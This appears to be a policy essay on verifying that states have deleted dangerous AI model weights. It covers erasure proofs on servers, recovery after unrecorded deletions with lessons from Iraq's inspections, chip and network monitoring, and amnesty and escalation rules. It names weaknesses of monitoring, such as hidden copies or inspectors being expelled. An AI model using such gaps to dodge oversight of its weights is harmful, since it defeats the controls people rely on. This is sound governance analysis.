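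The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun trying the method on AI servers, as samdorey reported in *Memory Wipes*. The engineers assume that a question and answer take a thousandth of a second, during which the server's main processor could perform about 40,900 hash calculations. They therefore arranged the random data so that rebuilding any missing piece would take at least 65,536 calculations. They estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks, but could take more than 24 hours with them. A test disk advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

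Operators would also have to wipe all the connected machines at once, or they could move the file from one to the next. The wiping software itself needs some memory, which samdorey expects to get below one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per system. The unwiped memory on about 1,900 systems could in principle still hold the two-terabyte model, so inspectors at a large data centre would have to check that memory as well.

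A machine that passes holds nothing else at that moment. The result doesn't show what the machine held before, or whether someone kept a copy on another drive. It also doesn't guarantee that the erased data can't be recovered later. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both distinguish these protocols from methods that put data beyond forensic recovery. Shredding is still better for a disk that has held the weights.

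### After an unrecorded deletion

If a state has already deleted a model without witnesses or a recorded hash, much as Iraq destroyed its weapons, it is too late to compute the hash. The state can still make its claim easier to check, but only if it acts quickly.

The state should first leave the remaining evidence undisturbed, as Iraq failed to do with its buried engine parts. It should keep its wiped drives, suspend the automatic deletion of logs, and ask cloud companies and network operators to preserve their logs too. If a data centre keeps logs for 90 days and the state comes forward 30 days after the deletion, the logs still cover the deletion and the 60 days before it, when someone might have made copies. If the state waits more than 90 days, the logs no longer cover the deletion.

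The state should then make all its corrections to the declaration at once, because each further admission makes the earlier ones harder to believe, as Iraq found in 1995. A correction made before inspectors have found anything is also much better evidence of good faith than one made afterwards, when the state may be admitting only what it thinks they already know. Where staff are guessing at a number, the state should label it as a guess, as Iraq should have done with its number of anthrax warheads.

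Inspectors would need to question the engineers soon after the deletion, separately and without officials present. An engineer can say which commands she ran and on which machines, and inspectors can check her account against the logs, which may be gone a year later. Baker and colleagues count interviews among the methods that need the least preparation, but the engineers would need protection from punishment for what they said. In 2002, Iraq instead held scientists personally responsible for any forbidden item the inspectors found.

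That order also shows why late disclosure needs an amnesty. An engineer who finds a forgotten backup should be able to report it without harming herself or her government, provided the government then deletes it in front of witnesses. Otherwise her safest course is to delete it quietly, which adds another unrecorded deletion. But if the amnesty had no time limit, a state could keep a copy and "discover" it only when inspectors came close. One solution would be an amnesty that covers all reported copies for the first six months, and after that only copies that staff report before inspectors have asked about the location.

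If an agreement made it routine to record deletions, a state that hadn't done so would be harder to believe, because missing records are much stronger evidence against an owner when most owners keep them.

### Monitoring the chips instead

If inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy, they can try to stop anyone from using it on a large scale, much as the Amorim panel proposed closer monitoring of Iraq's factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are the natural thing to watch because they are physical, so governments can find, count and restrict them.

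Running a model is much harder to police than training one. Barnett writes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the result. Inspectors could look for forbidden kinds of work or allow the chips to run only models on an approved list. The list would work better against a model the state claims to have deleted, because inspectors would only have to notice that something unapproved was running, without recognising what it was.

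*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to calculate hashes of all the data passing through. The owner would keep the data and the auditor would receive only the hashes. Later the auditor would choose some of the hashes, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. By Cankaya's figures, if one computation in a thousand is falsely declared, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, whatever the size of the data centre.

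These devices can't reveal chips in a building that inspectors don't know about. Tracking chips from the factory would help, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of tracking methods, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement. Some methods for controlling training would not help at all. For example, Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't train a large model together, but the groups could still use a hidden copy to answer text requests.

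Monitoring also lasts only as long as the state allows it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. A state with a hidden copy could expel the inspectors and run the model on its monitored chips the same day, while a state that had deleted it would first have to train a replacement. Chip monitoring is therefore an incomplete substitute for deletion, and Barnett concludes that never training a dangerous model would cost far less.

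### What is ready

| Measure | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation needed, but uncertain effect, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Hashes of files | In everyday use |
| Proofs of secure erasure | Tested on small devices; early trials on AI servers |
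| Exact re-running of a model's answers | Working prototype, not yet efficient, according to Cankaya |
| Network monitoring devices | Ordinary ones in commercial use; a version that rival states could rely on still needs building and testing |
| Meters and off-switches in AI chips | Research and development |

Most of the measures for witnessing a deletion are ready, unlike most of those for the fallback. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaty verification were still in development. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around monitoring devices, whether inside the chips or attached to them, until there has been substantial progress.

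Estimates of how long this will take are fairly optimistic, but they assume a serious effort by governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they installed new hardware and built a data centre that both sides had checked. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a processor that would monitor each AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant case. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

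### Secrecy, theft and cost

Governments will worry most about losing the weights to the inspectors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could wipe out years of technological advantage and remove a model's safeguards. A leak would also defeat the inspection's purpose by creating a copy outside anyone's control. Iraq's leaders had a comparable fear, and UNSCOM's dealings with foreign intelligence agencies showed that it had some basis.

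Inspectors never need to take the weights away, since hashes and sample answers are enough. The declaration is harder to make safe, because a list of every storage site would be very useful to anyone planning to steal the weights or bomb the sites. A state could add random characters to each entry, so that nobody could guess the entry from its hash, and deposit the hashes separately. It would then reveal the entries one at a time as inspectors visited. The inspectors would know from the start how many sites the state had declared, and the state could not change the list between visits.

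Deletion requires shredding some drives and perhaps going without the servers for a day or two, so cost is a weaker objection to it than to the fallback, which monitors hardware for years. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the fallback only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but these figures are design targets rather than measured costs.

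### Reluctance to delete for good

A government may also refuse to delete weights because it can't undo the deletion. Arms treaties usually let states withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw at six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A state that withdrew from an AI treaty could not get its deleted weights back. South Africa seems to have felt some of the same reluctance when it kept its emptied bombs until 1993.

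Instead of requiring full deletion, the two sides could keep one encrypted copy and divide the key so that neither could open it alone. The owner would then have less reason to hide another copy. But thieves might target the locked copy, and the owner might seize it in a crisis, although it would be useless without the other half of the key. Deletion is probably the better choice for a model that could do great harm from a single small cluster, but if a model is dangerous mainly when thousands of copies run at once, keeping a locked copy might be an acceptable risk in exchange for an agreement.

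### How much doubt to accept

Some doubt will remain whatever the parties choose, and they should decide how much they can accept before inspections start. The Amorim panel called this a policy judgement, but by then Iraq had been under sanctions for more than eight years. One approach is to ask how much doubt still leaves cheating unattractive. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography that a state that wants to avoid exposure will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 from a hidden copy and lose 100 if exposed, inspectors need more than a 10 per cent chance of finding the copy. If the copy could give the state a decisive military advantage, there may be no realistic inspection that would deter it.

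The parties also need a procedure for ambiguous findings. A hash may fail to match because of fraud, a software fault or a single corrupted bit, and the mismatch alone does not show which. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on such evidence. He wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Such a series cannot be relied on to reach a finding when the deletion was unrecorded, since UNSCOM and UNMOVIC investigated Iraq's anthrax for years without reaching one. An agreement should therefore allow for an unresolved case and set the consequences, such as closer monitoring of the state's chips for a fixed number of years.

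An agreement on AI should be equally definite about what the state gets in return. Iraq faced an all-or-nothing rule and came to doubt that the sanctions would ever end. An AI agreement could instead lift some restrictions once inspectors have checked the declaration, more after the witnessed deletion, and the rest after a set period of monitoring in which inspectors find no sign of the model. Each step should follow automatically from the inspectors' findings. If it needed a vote, a government with a veto could block it over one missing log.
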